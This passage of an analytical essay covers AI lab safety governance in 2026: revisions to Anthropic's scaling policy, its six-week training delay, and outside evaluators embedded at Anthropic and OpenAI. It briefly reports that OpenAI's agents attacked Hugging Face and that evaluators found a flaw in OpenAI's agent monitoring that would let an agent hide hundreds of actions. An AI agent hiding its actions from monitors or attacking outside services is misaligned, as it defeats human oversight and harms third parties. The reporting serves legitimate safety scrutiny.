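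Mowshowitz is harsher, arguing that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other later. That loss of trust is serious if the problem really is one of collective action, because companies can coordinate only if they believe each other. But Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. In a second commentary, Mowshowitz describes the new policy as a plan of action and not a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time.

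The policy's own list of changes gives some support to the complaint that Anthropic moves the goalposts. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, explaining that rushed tests were worse. It disclosed that it had just missed the old deadline by three days. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In both April and July 2026, it revised the automated-research threshold, which determines when the two promises to delay in Appendix A can apply.

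But some changes tightened the rules. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and since July Anthropic has had to disclose every redaction it makes in one. Anthropic seems to be rewriting its rules every few months rather than steadily loosening them. Such frequent changes make the rules harder for a rival or regulator to rely on, whether they get stricter or looser.

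The collective-action argument also has a gap, because it assumes that a pause would leave rivals' behaviour unchanged. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signalled that the danger was serious, and might have prompted others to act. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic campaign harder for regulation.

#### The delay of November 2026

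In the autumn of 2026, what Anthropic would do with a highly capable model became a practical question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic told investors in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

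Neither promise to delay seems to have applied. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. There is also little sign that all its competitors could show that catastrophic risk was contained.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and the model's behaviour. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

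CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also held back a model on its own in September, after its researchers raised concerns. So leading developers can hold models back, at least briefly, without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of its announcement, but one day's trading in a company listed for less than two weeks is weak evidence of what a delay costs financially.

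Six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause in the old policy, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller research projects in the meantime. The delay therefore weakens the claim that a careful company can't slow down alone, but does not refute it for longer periods. Amodei apparently still accepts the collective-action argument, since the same essay calls for federal legislation as the only way to ensure that most companies comply.

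### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This looks like a rare case of one developer matching another's safety practice within weeks.

In September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised on 12 September that they would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

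Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, states that Altman's promise was a response to Anthropic's. The timing and similar wording make this quite likely, but it is a commentator's reading, and no statement from OpenAI or account from inside the company confirms it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions Anthropic's plan as one of several things that came before Altman's promise. Another was the news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which had alarmed the public and the industry.

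OpenAI had also begun working with outside evaluators before Anthropic made its offer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to work inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents, including one that would have let an agent hide hundreds of actions. So Anthropic's offer can't have given OpenAI the idea, though it may have led OpenAI to promise more, or to do so sooner.

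By November, OpenAI had another reason to act. On 29 September, six leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, agreeing to have an independent auditor check their safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its November programme to this accord, and concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. A week before the accord, OpenAI had already said that outside groups would assess its models during training, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, noted that OpenAI named no partner or terms of access.

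Nothing published so far shows that Anthropic's programme caused OpenAI's. The best-supported account is that the summer's accidents pushed both companies in the same direction, Anthropic's offer probably prompted a matching promise from Altman, and the accord then gave OpenAI a less demanding commitment to fulfil.

OpenAI matched Anthropic's words more closely than it matched Anthropic's practice. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. The evaluators have no access to Slack, where OpenAI's employees talk to each other. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused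 to confirm something.

Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently left OpenAI, described outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, since Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Still, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which is one improvement on the summer's pilot, when METR and Redwood were not free to disclose what OpenAI redacted.

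Anthropic's arrangement has limits too. METR's November report omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk, because Anthropic redacted them. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who doubts that six people can audit such a company, since they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

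OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it hopes to help establish best practices. If regulators later base a requirement on current practice, it will matter a great deal whether they copy Anthropic's terms, OpenAI's, or only what the two have in common. Copying only the shared terms would let OpenAI's restrictions on talking to employees become the norm. Amodei has proposed writing employee-like access into federal law, which would set a fixed standard at roughly the level Altman promised in September.
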